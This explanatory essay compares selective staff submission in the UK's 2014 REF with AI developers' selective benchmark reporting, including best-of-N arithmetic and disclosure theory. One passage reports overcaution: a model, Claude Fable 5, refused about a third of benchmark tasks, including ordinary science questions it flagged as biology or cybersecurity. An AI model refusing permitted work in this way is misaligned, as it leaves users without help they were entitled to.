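# Selective submission in the UK Research Excellence Framework and in AI developers' benchmark reporting

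## What gets chosen in the REF and in an AI model release

Selective submission means putting forward only part of one's work for judgement, so that the published result covers only that part. In the UK's 2014 Research Excellence Framework (REF), each university chose which researchers to enter, and the averages that newspapers later printed described only those researchers. Similarly, when AI developers release a model, they publish some of the scores from the many tests they ran on it. In both cases, readers see the selected part but usually want to know about the pool, meaning everything the university or developer could have put forward.

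### What the REF is for and how it grades

The REF is a periodic assessment of research in UK universities. The UK was the first country to run such an assessment, in 1986, and ran it six times under other names before the 2014 round. Another round followed in 2021, and universities must submit to the next, REF 2029, by November 2028.

The REF's main purpose is to guide research funding. According to REF 2029 (2026), the team preparing the next round, the results inform the allocation of around £2 billion of public research funding each year. Universities receive this money as a block grant, which they can spend as they see fit, unlike a project grant. Nicholas Stern's *Building on Success and Learning from Experience* (2016), an independent review commissioned by the government, lists other purposes, including accountability for public spending and a regular benchmark of reputation. In 2014,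 funding and reputation rewarded different submissions, because funding grew with the number of researchers a university entered, provided their work earned high grades, while the best-known rankings used average grades.

The 2014 exercise divided research into 36 subject areas, called units of assessment, such as Clinical Medicine, Philosophy and Education. A university normally made one submission in each unit it entered, and a panel of experts in the subject graded it. REF 2014's *Assessment criteria and level definitions* lists the three elements the panels assessed. Outputs, such as articles and books, carried 65 per cent of the weight, and panels judged their originality, significance and rigour. Impact, the effect of the research outside academia, carried 20 per cent, and panels judged its reach and significance. The research environment carried the remaining 15 per cent, and panels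 judged its "vitality and sustainability".

Grades ran from four stars (4\*) down to one (1\*), with an unclassified grade below. For outputs, 4\* meant world-leading work, and 3\* meant internationally excellent work that fell short of the highest standard. Work that deserved international recognition got 2\*, and work that deserved only national recognition got 1\*.

Each submission received a profile showing the percentage of its work at each grade, rather than a single mark. *Funding in English Universities and its relationship to the Research Excellence Framework* (Kelly, 2016) gives the example of the University of Southampton's submission in Education, which covered 22 full-time-equivalent (FTE) staff, a count in which a half-time post is worth 0.5. The panel put 17.9 per cent of the outputs at 4\*, 51.3 per cent at 3\*, 29.5 per cent at 2\* and 1.3 per cent at 1\*. Those percentages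 fit a total of 78 outputs, with one at 1\*. Impact was graded much higher, with 76.7 per cent at 4\* and the rest at 3\*. After weighting, the overall profile was 31 per cent at 4\*, 47 per cent at 3\*, 21 per cent at 2\* and 1 per cent at 1\*.

Each of these percentages is a share of what the university submitted. If Southampton had education researchers whom it did not enter, their work is missing from the profile. It is not scored as zero, and the profile does not show that anything was left out.

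### The submission rule of 2014

To be eligible, an academic needed a contract of at least 0.2 FTE on 31 October 2013 and a job whose primary function was research, with or without teaching. Most research assistants fell outside the definition. Each university chose which of its eligible staff to enter. Each person entered normally had to supply four outputs from 2008 to 2013. The rules allowed fewer for early-career researchers, part-timers and people who had taken leave or had disabilities. Stern reports that 29.2 per cent of the staff submitted had fewer than four.

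Each researcher entered normally needed four outputs, but the department chose how many researchers to enter. A department with forty eligible researchers, all subject to the normal quota, could enter all forty with 160 outputs or ten of them with 40 outputs, and the panel would grade whichever submission it received. The department could not enter all forty with only the best article from each, so a researcher with one superb paper and three ordinary ones could lower its average.

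The number of staff submitted also determined how many impact case studies a department had to provide, each a written account of one effect of its research outside academia. Departments submitting fewer than 15 FTE staff needed two case studies. Those submitting 15 or more needed three, plus another for each further ten staff. A department near a threshold might therefore leave out a good researcher because it lacked a good extra case study, so an omission does not necessarily reflect a judgement of the researcher.

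Universities had their own estimates of how the pool would score before they decided which part of it to submit, but the public never saw those estimates. Stern puts the cost of the whole exercise at £246 million, of which universities spent £212 million on preparing their submissions. The largest part of that spending, £76 million, went on internal review groups and the academics who championed each unit. Some universities also hired consultants or staged elaborate mock assessments. Stern recommended that universities return all research-active staff in future, and the 2021 round removed their choice of staff.

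### How newspapers made rankings out of profiles

The Higher Education Funding Council for England published the 2014 profiles on 18 December without calculating an average for any university, as Kelly notes. Newspapers and magazines did that, usually as a grade point average (GPA), the mean star grade of what a university submitted, on a scale from 0 to 4. Times Higher Education merged each university's profiles into one, giving larger submissions more weight, and then averaged the stars (*REF 2014 results*, 2014). Cambridge's merged profile was 47 per cent at 4\*, 40 per cent at 3\*, 12 per cent at 2\* and 1 per cent at 1\*, which makes a GPA of 3.33.

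That placed Cambridge fifth. Times Higher Education's full table, *Research Excellence Framework 2014* (2014), ranked the Institute of Cancer Research first at 3.40, with 103 FTE staff in two units, followed by Imperial College at 3.36, the London School of Economics at 3.35 and Oxford at 3.34. Differences of a hundredth of a point separated universities of very different sizes, and a modest change in which staff each had entered would probably have reordered them.

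The ranking took no account of how many eligible staff each university had left out. The Higher Education Statistics Agency published a count of eligible staff on the same day, but too late for the magazine's deadline. O'Leary, in *Rankings data tables and spin*, written the day after the results, puts the delay at ten hours and calls it inexplicable. By then Oxford had claimed first place for its volume of world-leading research, University College London for its GPA multiplied by the number of staff it entered, and Imperial for its share of work in the top two grades. Cambridge led the universities when O'Leary adjusted the GPA for intensity, the share of eligible staff whom a university submitted. O'Leary found nothing fraudulent in the three universities' claims, each of which was accurate about the measure that university had picked.

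In its 2015 report on REF league tables, the Royal Statistical Society (RSS) attributes what it calls the "strategic" exclusion of eligible staff mainly to the case-study thresholds and to universities expecting, correctly, that the most prominent rankings would ignore selectivity. A university that entered fewer people to raise its average gave up some claim to funding, and the RSS grants that institutions had valid reasons for weighing funding and ranking differently.

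### How a developer makes a release table

When a company releases an AI model, its announcement usually includes a table of scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. SWE-bench Verified, for example, tests coding, and GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions. The table compares the new model with earlier models and a few rivals. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, collected scores for 34 leading models from ten developers and reports that most scores in circulation come from first-party evaluation, meaning testing by the developer, and appear in technical documents and blog posts. Independent verification follows weeks or months later.

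The choice of benchmarks can decide whether a model looks ahead of its rivals or level with them. In Amin's data, the five best coding models score within 1.3 percentage points of one another on SWE-bench Verified, but their scores on the science questions span 9.1 points. Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), an outside tester's page on an Anthropic model, shows the model ranking first on four benchmarks and 22nd of 48 on another. A table of these results would be accurate with or without the fifth benchmark.

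Developers also choose the setup, which includes the prompts, the tools the model may use, the computing budget and the surrounding software. Amin drew a trend line that predicts a model's science score from its coding score. The distance of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from that line changed by 7.8 percentage points between two levels of computing effort. Anthropic's release table for Fable 5.1 gives scores on one reasoning test both with and without tools. The software company Vellum points out in its commentary on the table that only 1.4 points separate Fable 5.1 and its two predecessors when all three have tools, but the new model leads both by 3 points without them. A developer that reported only one set of scores could choose whether to show a narrow lead or a clear one.

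Scores also vary between runs of the same model on the same benchmark. Vals AI gives error margins for most of its Fable 5.1 figures, ranging from zero to almost six points. A developer has to decide how many runs to make and whether to report a typical score, the mean or the highest. Before release, it may also have several variants of the model to choose from. Testing several variants or runs and publishing only the top score is called best-of-N.

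Decisions about which tasks count and what counts as a failure are less visible. They became awkward with Claude Fable 5, whose safeguards block some requests. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes what happened on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks with checkable results. Fable 5 refused about 35 per cent of the tasks, including some ordinary science questions that it had flagged as biology or cybersecurity, and handed them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The evaluators made two comparisons with other models, one on only the tasks that Fable 5 had answered alone and another that included the tasks on which Opus 4.8 had helped. Neither comparison is obviously the right one, because the first leaves out a non-random set of about a third of the tasks and the second partly measures a different model.

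Anthropic faced the same problem in the Fable 5.1 release table but applied a different rule. On AutomationBench, a test of business workflows, it gave Fable 5 a zero wherever the safeguards had intervened, and disclosed this in a note. Fable 5.1 scored 31.4 per cent and Fable 5 scored 17.1, which Vellum calls the biggest relative jump in the table. Some of that jump may reflect the blocked tasks rather than a difference in skill. The comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 19.6 per cent, does not depend on how Anthropic scored Fable 5, so a reader's impression also depends on which other models the table includes.

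### Matching the two sets of choices

Choices in the REF correspond roughly to choices in an AI model release. The pairing below is an analogy based on how each system works, not on any study comparing them.

| In the REF of 2014 | In a model release | Where the match is loose |
|---|---|---|
| Which staff to enter | Which variants or runs to publish | Colleagues are different people with different work. Runs of one model differ partly by chance, and a developer can make more of them. Leaving out staff could cost a university funding, while leaving out a run costs nothing directly. |
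| Which outputs each person supplies | Which tasks count towards the score | Universities picked outputs from each person's own work. The benchmark's makers write the tasks, and a developer that runs the full set picks none. Panels graded outputs by judgement; a benchmark has a scoring rule. |
| Which units of assessment to enter | Which benchmarks to report | The funding bodies fixed a list of 36 units to cover every subject. Nobody fixes the list of benchmarks, and anyone can add to it. |

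The discussion below relies mostly on the first row, although the analogy is also weakest there. Variants are somewhat like staff, since they differ in quality. Repeated runs of one finished model are more like having the same panel grade an article several times and keeping the best grade, which no university could do.

A larger difference is that developers have no quota and no common rulebook. A university in 2014 could choose which staff to submit, but it then had to provide a set number of outputs and case studies, in a set form, by the same deadline as everyone else. Developers have no equivalent rules on how many benchmarks to report, how many runs to average or which rivals to include. The REF also had an official count of eligible staff, which was published late and had flaws, but anyone could use it to work out roughly what share of its pool a university had submitted. AI releases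 have no counterpart, so a reader of a release table generally does not know how many variants, runs or benchmarks the developer tried.

Even in the REF, where that count existed, a higher published average did not necessarily mean better research. Cardiff University and King's College London tied for 22nd place on GPA in 2008, then came sixth and seventh in 2014. Times Higher Education reported that Cardiff had cut its submission from 1,030 FTE staff to 738, while King's had raised its own from 1,172 to 1,369. King's was still selective, entering only 80 per cent of its eligible staff by O'Leary's figures. We would expect Cardiff's average to rise whether its research had improved as much as King's or hardly at all. The RSS says it is impossible to conclude from a ranking of this kind whether the higher-placed university has better research or "has just been more selective". Readers of an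 AI release table face the same difficulty, usually with less information to resolve it. How far can anyone infer the quality of the whole pool from the part that is published, and what would they need to know about the selection to do it?

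## The arithmetic of reporting a selected part

### Leaving out part of a pool

A hypothetical department has 40 eligible researchers. A panel would grade the work of 20 of them at 3.4 stars on average, and the work of the other 20 at 2.4. If the department enters everyone, its GPA is 2.9. If it enters only the stronger 20, its GPA is 3.4, although nobody's research has improved. Half a star was a large margin in the 2014 tables, where 0.07 separated first place from fifth.

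A reader who sees only the 3.4 can still work out something about the pool, as long as they know what share of it the figure covers. Call that share s, the published mean m, and the unknown mean of the omitted researchers u. The mean of the whole pool is then:

s × m + (1 − s) × u

The omitted researchers' average, u, could be anything from 0 to 4. Setting u to 0 gives a lower limit of s × m, and setting it to 4 gives an upper limit of s × m + (1 − s) × 4. Here s is 0.5 and m is 3.4, so the pool's mean lies between 1.7 and 3.7. The distance between the limits is always 4 × (1 − s), whatever the value of m. It is 0.2 for a department that enters 95 per cent of its staff and 2 for one that enters half.

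Those limits allow for some implausible cases, such as a department leaving out all its best people. If the omitted researchers are no better on average than the ones entered, the upper limit falls to 3.4. If, in addition, the weakest person entered averaged 2.8 and the department chose strictly by grade, it falls to 3.1. But both reductions depend on assumptions about how the department chose, and the case-study thresholds gave departments reasons to leave out good researchers.

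Even with generous assumptions, we may not be able to tell which of two departments is better. Suppose a rival enters 90 per cent of its staff and gets 3.1. Its pool averages between 2.79 and 3.19, which is within the first department's range. If the rival's omitted tenth would have averaged 2.0, its pool averages 2.99, and the first department has the better pool only if its omitted half averages more than 2.58. We can't tell from a table of GPAs whether it does.

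Times Higher Education tried to correct for this in a second ranking, which multiplied each university's GPA by its intensity, giving s × m, the lower limit. The magazine acknowledged that this method in effect scores the research of anyone left out as zero, which the RSS calls unrealistic and too harsh on selective universities. The method would score our department at 1.7 when its pool averages 2.9. The adjusted score also depends heavily on s. For a university with a GPA of 3.4, an error of five percentage points in s changes the score by 0.17. The official count of eligible staff was only an estimate, and in some subjects universities had entered more people than it showed as eligible.

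The lower limit is useful because no university can raise it by leaving someone out. Submitting another researcher can add to the total but never reduce it, and the number of eligible staff stays the same.

The arithmetic so far treats a GPA as an average over people, which is true only of the outputs element. Outputs carried 65 per cent of the weight in 2014, so a gain of half a star on outputs would raise the overall GPA by about 0.33 if the grades for impact and environment stayed the same. The influence of outputs on rankings could be smaller still, because universities differed less on outputs than on the other two elements. In Mathematical Sciences, the RSS calculated effective weights of 37 per cent for outputs, 31 for impact and 32 for environment. A weak case study might therefore have hurt a department's rank more than a weak researcher would.

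### Keeping the best of several scores

Now suppose a developer runs one finished model several times on the same benchmark and publishes only the highest score. Assume the scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, around the model's true average. The standard deviation measures their spread, and about two thirds of scores fall within one standard deviation of the average.

With two runs, the higher score lies above the midpoint by half the gap between the two scores. The gap averages 1.13 standard deviations, so the developer gains 0.56 on average. With N runs, the expected maximum is the integral of x × N × φ(x) × Φ(x)^(N−1) over all values of x. Here N × φ(x) is the density for one of the N runs scoring x, and Φ(x)^(N−1) is the probability that the other N − 1 score below x, making x the top score. The last column below converts the results into percentage points for a benchmark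 whose scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points.

| Runs | Expected top score, in standard deviations above the average | In points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.3 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.8 |

The gain grows quickly at first and then slows down. Going from one run to ten adds 2.3 points, and going from ten to a hundred adds another 1.5. A reader could make a decent correction with even a rough idea of N, but not without one. The limits from the last example do not help, because a single published score might be all of the pool or a hundredth of it. An undeserved 2.8 points can matter a good deal when, as Amin found, the five best coding models are within 1.3 points of one another.

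Picking the best of several variants is different because their true averages can differ. Suppose a developer has ten variants whose true averages have a standard deviation of 2 points. It runs each once, and luck adds variation with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Variances add, so the observed scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points (the square root of 4 + 2.25). On average, the best score will be just under 3.9 points above that of the average variant. That lead divides in proportion to the two variances, so about 2.5 points of it reflect a better variant and about 1.4 are luck.

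If the developer releases the winning variant, its customers get the 2.5 points, though a fresh run of it would score 1.4 points lower on average. If the developer releases a different variant, customers may get none of the lead.

The REF has no close equivalent to the part of a best-of-N score that comes from luck. A university chose which staff to submit using its own estimates, some of which were surely too high, but the panel then graded the work afresh and the public saw only the panel's grades. An over-optimistic estimate might get a weak article into the submission, but it could not raise the published grade. A 2014 GPA was therefore a fair measure of the submitted work, apart from the panel's own errors, and misled only people who took it to describe the whole pool. In best-of-N, the developer chooses a model by its score and publishes that same score, which is therefore too high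 even as a measure of the chosen model.

### Choosing which tests to report

Suppose a developer has tested its model and a rival on 20 benchmarks. The two models are equally good overall, but the gap between them varies across benchmarks, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 points. The developer publishes the eight benchmarks on which its model compares best. On average, the eight highest of 20 such results lie 0.93 standard deviations above the mean, so the published table would typically show an average lead of about 2.8 points.

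A developer's lead from selective reporting depends more on how many benchmarks it leaves out than on how many it publishes. Publishing the best eight of ten would give a lead of about 1 point, and publishing the best eight of 40 would give about 4. A developer that tested on 20 and dropped only its two worst results would gain about half a point.

If each benchmark is equally likely to favour either model and the results are independent, the developer will have at least eight wins to choose from about 87 per cent of the time. About 74 per cent of the time, both developers could use the same 20 results to each publish a table of eight benchmarks on which their own model wins.

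Scores on real benchmarks are correlated. A model that does well on one coding test will probably do well on the next, so a developer has less room to select among five similar tests than among five independent ones. Selection exaggerates only the part of a model's lead that varies between benchmarks. If a model beats its rival by 5 points on every test, its reported lead will be 5 points whichever tests the developer chooses.

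The eight published leads may also be genuine, apart from the luck in each score. In this respect, choosing benchmarks is more like choosing staff than choosing runs. Someone who reran the eight tests would get much the same results, and would have to run the other twelve to learn what the report omitted.

### What it cost a university to leave someone out

Universities had a reason to limit how many staff they left out, because entering fewer people could reduce their funding. Under the 2001 assessment, however, each department received one of seven ratings, and only the top three brought in any of this money. According to Radcliffe's *The history and future of QR funding for research*, entering one researcher too many could drop a department below the top three and leave it without this funding for seven years. Leaving out weaker staff could therefore protect both income and reputation.

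The 2008 round replaced single ratings with profiles. England's funding council, HEFCE, then gave each star grade a weight and multiplied the result by the number of FTE staff entered. Radcliffe lists the weights:

| Grade | 2010–11 | 2011–12 | 2012–13 | 2015–16 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4\* | 9 | 9 | 3 | 4 |
| 3\* | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2\* | 1 | 0.294 | 0 | 0 |
| 1\* or unclassified | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

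By the time universities chose which staff to submit for 2014, work at 2\* earned nothing and work at 4\* earned three times as much as work at 3\*. The four-to-one ratio came later. HEFCE's *Funding for universities and colleges for 2013-14 to 2015-16* (2015), a letter sent to universities two months after the results, explains that the volume of 4\* work had risen by 70 per cent since 2008 while the budget had stayed flat. A higher weight for 4\* limited the fall in what each piece of 4\* work would earn. The *Mainstream quality-related research (QR) funding technical guide* from UKRI, which is now responsible for the grant, still sets the quality score at four times the share of 4\* work plus the share of 3\* work.

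In Times Higher Education's *Reform of research funding formula will benefit elites, says REF critic*, Professor Sayer predicted that the change would make universities even more selective about which staff they submitted. A former HEFCE director expected funding to stay about as concentrated as before. Sayer's prediction was never properly tested, because universities could not choose which staff to submit in the next round.

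We can use Kelly's figures for Education at Southampton to work out how much funding one person was worth. HEFCE did not publish its rates, so Kelly calculated them from the grants. For each full-time-equivalent researcher, 3\* work in Education earned £8,013 a year for outputs, £1,748 for impact and £1,265 for environment, and 4\* work earned four times as much. Southampton's 22 staff brought in £216,666 for outputs, £126,920 for impact and £45,214 for environment.

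HEFCE also multiplied the impact and environment grades by the number of staff, so each person entered brought in about £7,800 a year under those two headings, whatever the quality of their own articles. The next table uses Kelly's figures to estimate what a 23rd full-time researcher would have added if the rates and the department's other grades had stayed the same. The department's GPA for outputs alone was 2.86.

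| The new researcher's four outputs | Change in outputs GPA | Extra funding per year |
|---|---|---|
| All 4\* | +0.05 | £39,900 |
| All 3\* | +0.01 | £15,800 |
| Two 3\*, two 2\* | −0.02 | £11,800 |
| All 2\* | −0.04 | £7,800 |

Submitting a researcher whose work is below the department's average brings in money but can lower the department's rank. A researcher with only 2\* work adds nothing to the payment for outputs, but leaving that person out reduces the other two payments. In a stronger department, the conflict also applies to researchers with better work. If the existing staff average 3.4, a colleague whose work is all 3\* lowers the average while still earning the department money.

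Case-study thresholds could reverse the financial incentive. At 25 FTE staff, Southampton would have needed a fourth case study. If the only one available was worth 2\* and the impact grade was a simple average of the case studies (a cruder method than the panels used), going from 24 staff to 25 would have cost the department about £30,000 a year in impact funding. A 25th researcher with all 3\* outputs would have brought in about £10,000 for outputs and environment, leaving the department about £20,000 worse off.

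Departments seem to have noticed the thresholds. The RSS counted 384 submissions within one FTE below a threshold and only 52 within one FTE above. That difference is hard to explain by chance, but we can't tell from the counts whether people were left out because they were weak researchers or because including them would have taken the submission over a threshold.

Across English universities, Kelly found that this kind of funding had a correlation of 0.97 with the number of staff entered and 0.58 with GPA. Kelly concludes that universities wanting money should enter as many people as possible. The formula supports that advice better than the correlations do. The correlation between funding and GPA rose to 0.94 when Kelly compared universities' rank order instead, since large universities also tend to get high grades.

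To remove the conflict, the RSS proposed that league tables rank universities by their funding weights per eligible researcher, with omitted staff counting as zero. This treats omitted work as 2\* at best, which is much less severe than treating it as worthless. Suppose that in the department of 40, the stronger half's work is 50 per cent 4\*, 40 per cent 3\* and 10 per cent 2\*, and the weaker half's is 10 per cent 4\*, 30 per cent 3\*, 50 per cent 2\* and 10 per cent 1\*. With the three-to-one weights, the department scores 1.25 if it enters everyone and 0.95 if it enters half. Entering half therefore lowers its score by about a quarter, compared with two fifths when GPA is multiplied by intensity. The proposed measure still understates the department's quality, because some of the omitted work was good enough to earn funding.

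AI developers have no such trade-off, because nobody pays them per benchmark or per run. Any penalty has to come from readers who notice what is missing and think less of the model.

### What readers can infer from silence

Two economists argued in 1981 that this kind of suspicion could be enough to make a seller disclose everything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, describes a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples, who can be vague about the contents but cannot lie. If the seller labels a box "at least six apples", a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven. The buyer also concludes that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller may as well give the exact number.

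Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* shows the same process with students' grades. Suppose their averages are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0, and at first only students above 3.8 reveal theirs. The remaining students have a mean of 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would do better by revealing their grades. Once they do, the mean of the rest falls to 2.45, which gives students between 2.45 and 2.9 a reason to reveal theirs. This continues until only a student with exactly 2.0 has nothing to gain.

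Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, considers a salesman with N facts about a product, who can withhold any of them but cannot misstate them. The salesman ends up disclosing everything that matters to the buyer. Milgrom notes that this requires the buyer to be able to tell when the salesman is hiding something, which amounts to being able to check the claim "I have reported everything I know".

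In another version, the buyer can take in only k of the N facts. The salesman reports the best k, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. This is close to a release table with room for eight benchmarks. If readers knew that the eight were chosen from 20, and how much results usually varied, they could correct for the selection by subtracting 2.8 points from the apparent lead.

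The 2014 REF came fairly close to Milgrom's conditions, since the number of eligible staff was public. Grossman's suspicious buyer would multiply GPA by intensity, which counts everyone left out as scoring zero. Many universities left people out anyway, probably because the compilers of the best-known rankings did not do this.

Even a suspicious reader of an AI release can't tell what was left out, because the full pool of results isn't visible. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would not harm their firms commercially if released. In the model that grew from that paper, as set out in Smith's lecture, there is some probability, p, that a manager has no information and cannot prove it. Silence might then mean bad news or no news, so managers with bad news can stay silent and be mistaken for managers with no news.

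Suppose a fifth of the students have no grades yet, and would average 3.0 if they did. By Smith's equation, the 31 per cent of graded students with averages below about 2.62 stay silent, and readers treat every silent student as having a 2.62. A student with a 2.1 gains half a point by staying silent. The students without grades lose almost 0.4 because readers suspect them of hiding a low average. If half of the students had no grades, the cut-off would rise to 2.83 and 41 per cent of the others would stay silent.

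A missing benchmark score is ambiguous in the same way. The developer may have disliked the result, or it may never have run the test. The more often developers skip benchmarks for innocent reasons, the safer it is to hide a bad score. Smith also describes models in which firms with middling news don't disclose it because disclosure costs money. That explanation seems weaker here, since a developer that has already run a test can add the score to a table at almost no cost.

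Milgrom mentioned the case in which nobody can verify N but left it for others to study. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026) models a situation very like best-of-N, in which a sender can run extra experiments in private and reveal any subset of the outcomes, and the receiver never learns how many experiments were run. A receiver who takes the revealed outcomes at face value may therefore reach a different belief from one who allows for hidden outcomes.

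*Private Experimentation, Data Truncation, and Verifiable Disclosure* (2023) summarises Henry's 2009 result that a sender may do more research when it is hidden than when it is visible, to offset the receiver's suspicion that the results are selective.

Readers also cannot count on a selectively reported table to look too good. In *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data* (2022), the sender does best by claiming to be somewhat better than it is and then releasing a large body of data that looks as honest data would if the claim were true. Such data would normally include some poor results. By the same logic, a release table in which the new model loses on a few benchmarks is not necessarily complete.

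### How much choice to allow

If readers cannot undo the selection, a rule can limit it beforehand. Fishman and Hagerty (1990), in *The Optimal Amount of Discretion to Allow in Disclosure*, study whether someone who can disclose only part of their information should be free to choose which part. They show that under certain circumstances, rules that restrict the choice make disclosures more informative.

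If someone else picks eight of the 20 benchmarks at random before any testing, the average lead in the table will typically miss the average over all 20 by about 0.8 points, and is as likely to be too low as too high. If the developer picks the eight after testing, the table overstates the lead by about 2.8 points on average. A drawback of random selection is that it might leave out the task a particular customer cares about. The rule is most useful to readers who do not know how many benchmarks the developer tried, because they cannot correct for the selection themselves.

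The 2014 REF fixed the number of outputs per person but let universities choose which staff to submit, and universities varied widely in how selective they were.

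## University records: who was left out in 2014

In 2014, Cambridge and Queen's University Belfast entered about 95 per cent of their eligible staff, while Southampton Solent entered 7 per cent. These shares come from administrative records, which show how many people each university left out and roughly who they were. The records can't show how good the omitted research was, because no panel graded it, and they rarely show why a university left someone out.

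### How HESA counted eligible staff

There is no reliable count of the staff left out of earlier exercises. The funding council's figures for 2001 suggest that universities entered around 60 per cent of about 80,000 research-active staff. For the 2008 Research Assessment Exercise (RAE), the REF's predecessor, the council decided not to collect the number left out. Times Higher Education's *Number of staff entered for RAE rises by 12%* (2008) reports the council's reasons: the exercise existed to allocate funding, which did not depend on that number, and collecting it would have added to universities' work.

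The Higher Education Statistics Agency (HESA), which gathers staff data from universities, planned to fill the gap. *Hesa to report RAE exclusions* (Times Higher Education, 2008) describes an agreement to publish the figures alongside the results, with an opt-out for universities. HESA abandoned the plan six months later. *Key RAE data will not be published by Hesa* (Newman, 2008) reports that some members of the Russell Group of large research universities had obtained legal advice that the definition of eligible staff was too unclear for the data to be reliable. The 1994 Group of smaller research universities, whose members tended to enter a higher share of their staff, was angry. Each side had an interest in the outcome, but the definition does seem to have been a real problem, since HESA accepted that universities could reasonably have sent in figures that were not comparable.

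HESA's *Publication of contextual data to the Research Excellence Framework 2014* (2013) sets out how HESA used its existing staff record for 2014. HESA followed the REF's eligibility rules as closely as the record allowed, but left out all research assistants. The REF measured FTE on a single census date, 31 October 2013, whereas the staff record covers a whole year, so a full-time lecturer who left halfway through appears in it as 0.5. HESA scaled these figures back up to 1. Universities could preview their figures and ask HESA to withhold them, although HESA warned that anyone could still request them under freedom of information law.

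The count could be too high or too low. According to HESA's *Contextual data for the Research Excellence Framework 2014*, the count misses staff employed by the colleges of Oxford and Cambridge, which makes those universities' shares look too high. It may also include temporary staff covering for absent colleagues, which would make a university's share look too low. An academic with research in their contract also may not be doing any research.

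Some of the largest errors came from the universities. When Times Higher Education published its full weighted rankings in January 2015, it knew of at least two universities that disputed their figures. HESA's notes now list nine universities with coding errors, and most of the nine had failed to label research assistants as such. Aberdeen had mislabelled 410 people. Its published share of staff submitted was 52 per cent, or 597 FTE out of 1,158. If all 410 were full-time and included in that total, the true share was about 80 per cent, and Aberdeen's weighted rank would rise from 57th to around 32nd. The same correction for Heriot-Watt, which had mislabelled 191 staff, would raise its share from 57 to about 82 per cent and its rank from 53rd to about 22nd.

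It is unclear whether Cardiff's often-quoted share of 62 per cent is far from the true figure. HESA withdrew Cardiff's figure because the university had mislabelled around 595 research assistants. But the published total of 1,182 eligible FTE can't have wrongly included all of them as full-time staff, because subtracting 595 leaves 587, fewer than the 738 FTE Cardiff entered.

The share of staff entered also depends on which staff are counted. Times Higher Education's *Early career academics make mark on REF* (2014) puts it at 28 per cent of all academics in post. HEFCE's *Selection of staff for inclusion in the REF 2014* (2015), which counts people rather than FTE, puts it at 54 per cent of eligible staff, or 61 per cent excluding departments that entered nobody. By HEFCE's count, universities left out about 45,000 eligible people. Roughly 11,300 worked in departments that made no submission.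 The other 33,750 had colleagues in the same subject who were entered, and HEFCE notes that people are more likely to see their omission as a judgement on the individual.

### What weighting did to the rankings

Multiplying each university's GPA by the share of staff it entered moved some universities by dozens of places. The news site Wonkhe published figures for 128 institutions, including these:

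| Institution | GPA | Rank by GPA | Share entered | Rank after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queen's University Belfast | 2.99 | 42= | 95% | 8= |
| Loughborough | 2.95 | 49= | 88% | 14 |
| Brunel | 2.67 | 75= | 85% | 40 |
| Writtle College | 1.29 | 128 | 95% | 61 |
| Cardiff | 3.27 | 6 | 62% | 50 |
| Cranfield | 3.07 | 31= | 37% | 64 |
| Sheffield Hallam | 2.76 | 63= | 16% | 109= |
| Cardiff Metropolitan | 3.00 | 41 | 9% | 123= |

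Individual subjects changed too. Only 13 of the 36 had the same university in first place on both measures, according to Times Higher Education.

Bob Allison, Loughborough's vice-chancellor, told the magazine that an unweighted table partly rewards a university for leaving out "a large group of staff who would have dragged down your GPA". Loughborough gained 35 places from the weighting, and Brunel and Queen's, where senior figures also approved of it, gained about as many, so their support is unsurprising. Warwick's director of strategic planning also endorsed the weighting, which is more persuasive because Warwick slipped from joint eighth to 11th.

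Weighting also exposes claims that go beyond the work a university submitted. On results day, Cardiff's vice-chancellor credited its rank to "the excellence and hard work of all our staff". Readers of the press release could not tell that the panels had seen work from only some of those staff.

Writtle College illustrates the problem with scoring omitted staff as zero. It had the lowest GPA of all 128 institutions, but it entered 12 of its 13 FTE staff and so rose to 61st, one place above the Open University, which had a GPA of 2.91 and entered 41 per cent of its staff. Writtle's research would have been better overall only if the Open University's omitted staff averaged less than about 0.2 stars, which would mean that nearly all their work was unclassified.

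The order of Cardiff and Queen's is less clear. Suppose the published shares are accurate and the few people Queen's left out would have averaged 2 stars. Cardiff then had the better pool if its omitted staff would have averaged more than about 2.4 stars. That is quite possible, so we can't safely conclude from either ranking which university was better.

A university can also improve its share by changing people's contracts. The RSS points out that the count excludes staff on teaching-only contracts, and that universities vary considerably in how many of these contracts they use. A lecturer who moved to one before the census date would no longer be counted, and the university would look less selective. The RSS therefore wants such league tables to show what proportion of all academic staff the count covers.

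### Stopping just short of a threshold

The smallest submissions needed two impact case studies, with a third required at 15 FTE staff and one more for every 10 after that. Case studies made up 16 per cent of the overall profile, and a written statement about the department's approach to impact made up another 4 per cent.

A hypothetical department has 26 full-time researchers and three good case studies, one worth 4\* and two worth 3\*. It would need a fourth case study to enter either 25 or 26 researchers, so with only three it would have to leave out two people. Those two have only 3\* outputs, and the outputs of the other 24 are 20 per cent 4\*, 50 per cent 3\* and 30 per cent 2\*. The department's environment is 25 per cent 4\*, 50 per cent 3\* and 25 per cent 2\*, and its impact statement is worth 3\*. The next table uses the funding weights in force when universities were choosing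 staff, with the smaller submission's funding set at 100.

| Submission | GPA | Funding |
|---|---|---|
| 24 staff, three case studies | 2.99 | 100 |
| 26 staff, fourth case study worth 3\* | 2.98 | 105 |
| 26 staff, fourth case study worth 2\* | 2.94 | 102 |
| 26 staff, fourth case study worth 1\* | 2.90 | 102 |

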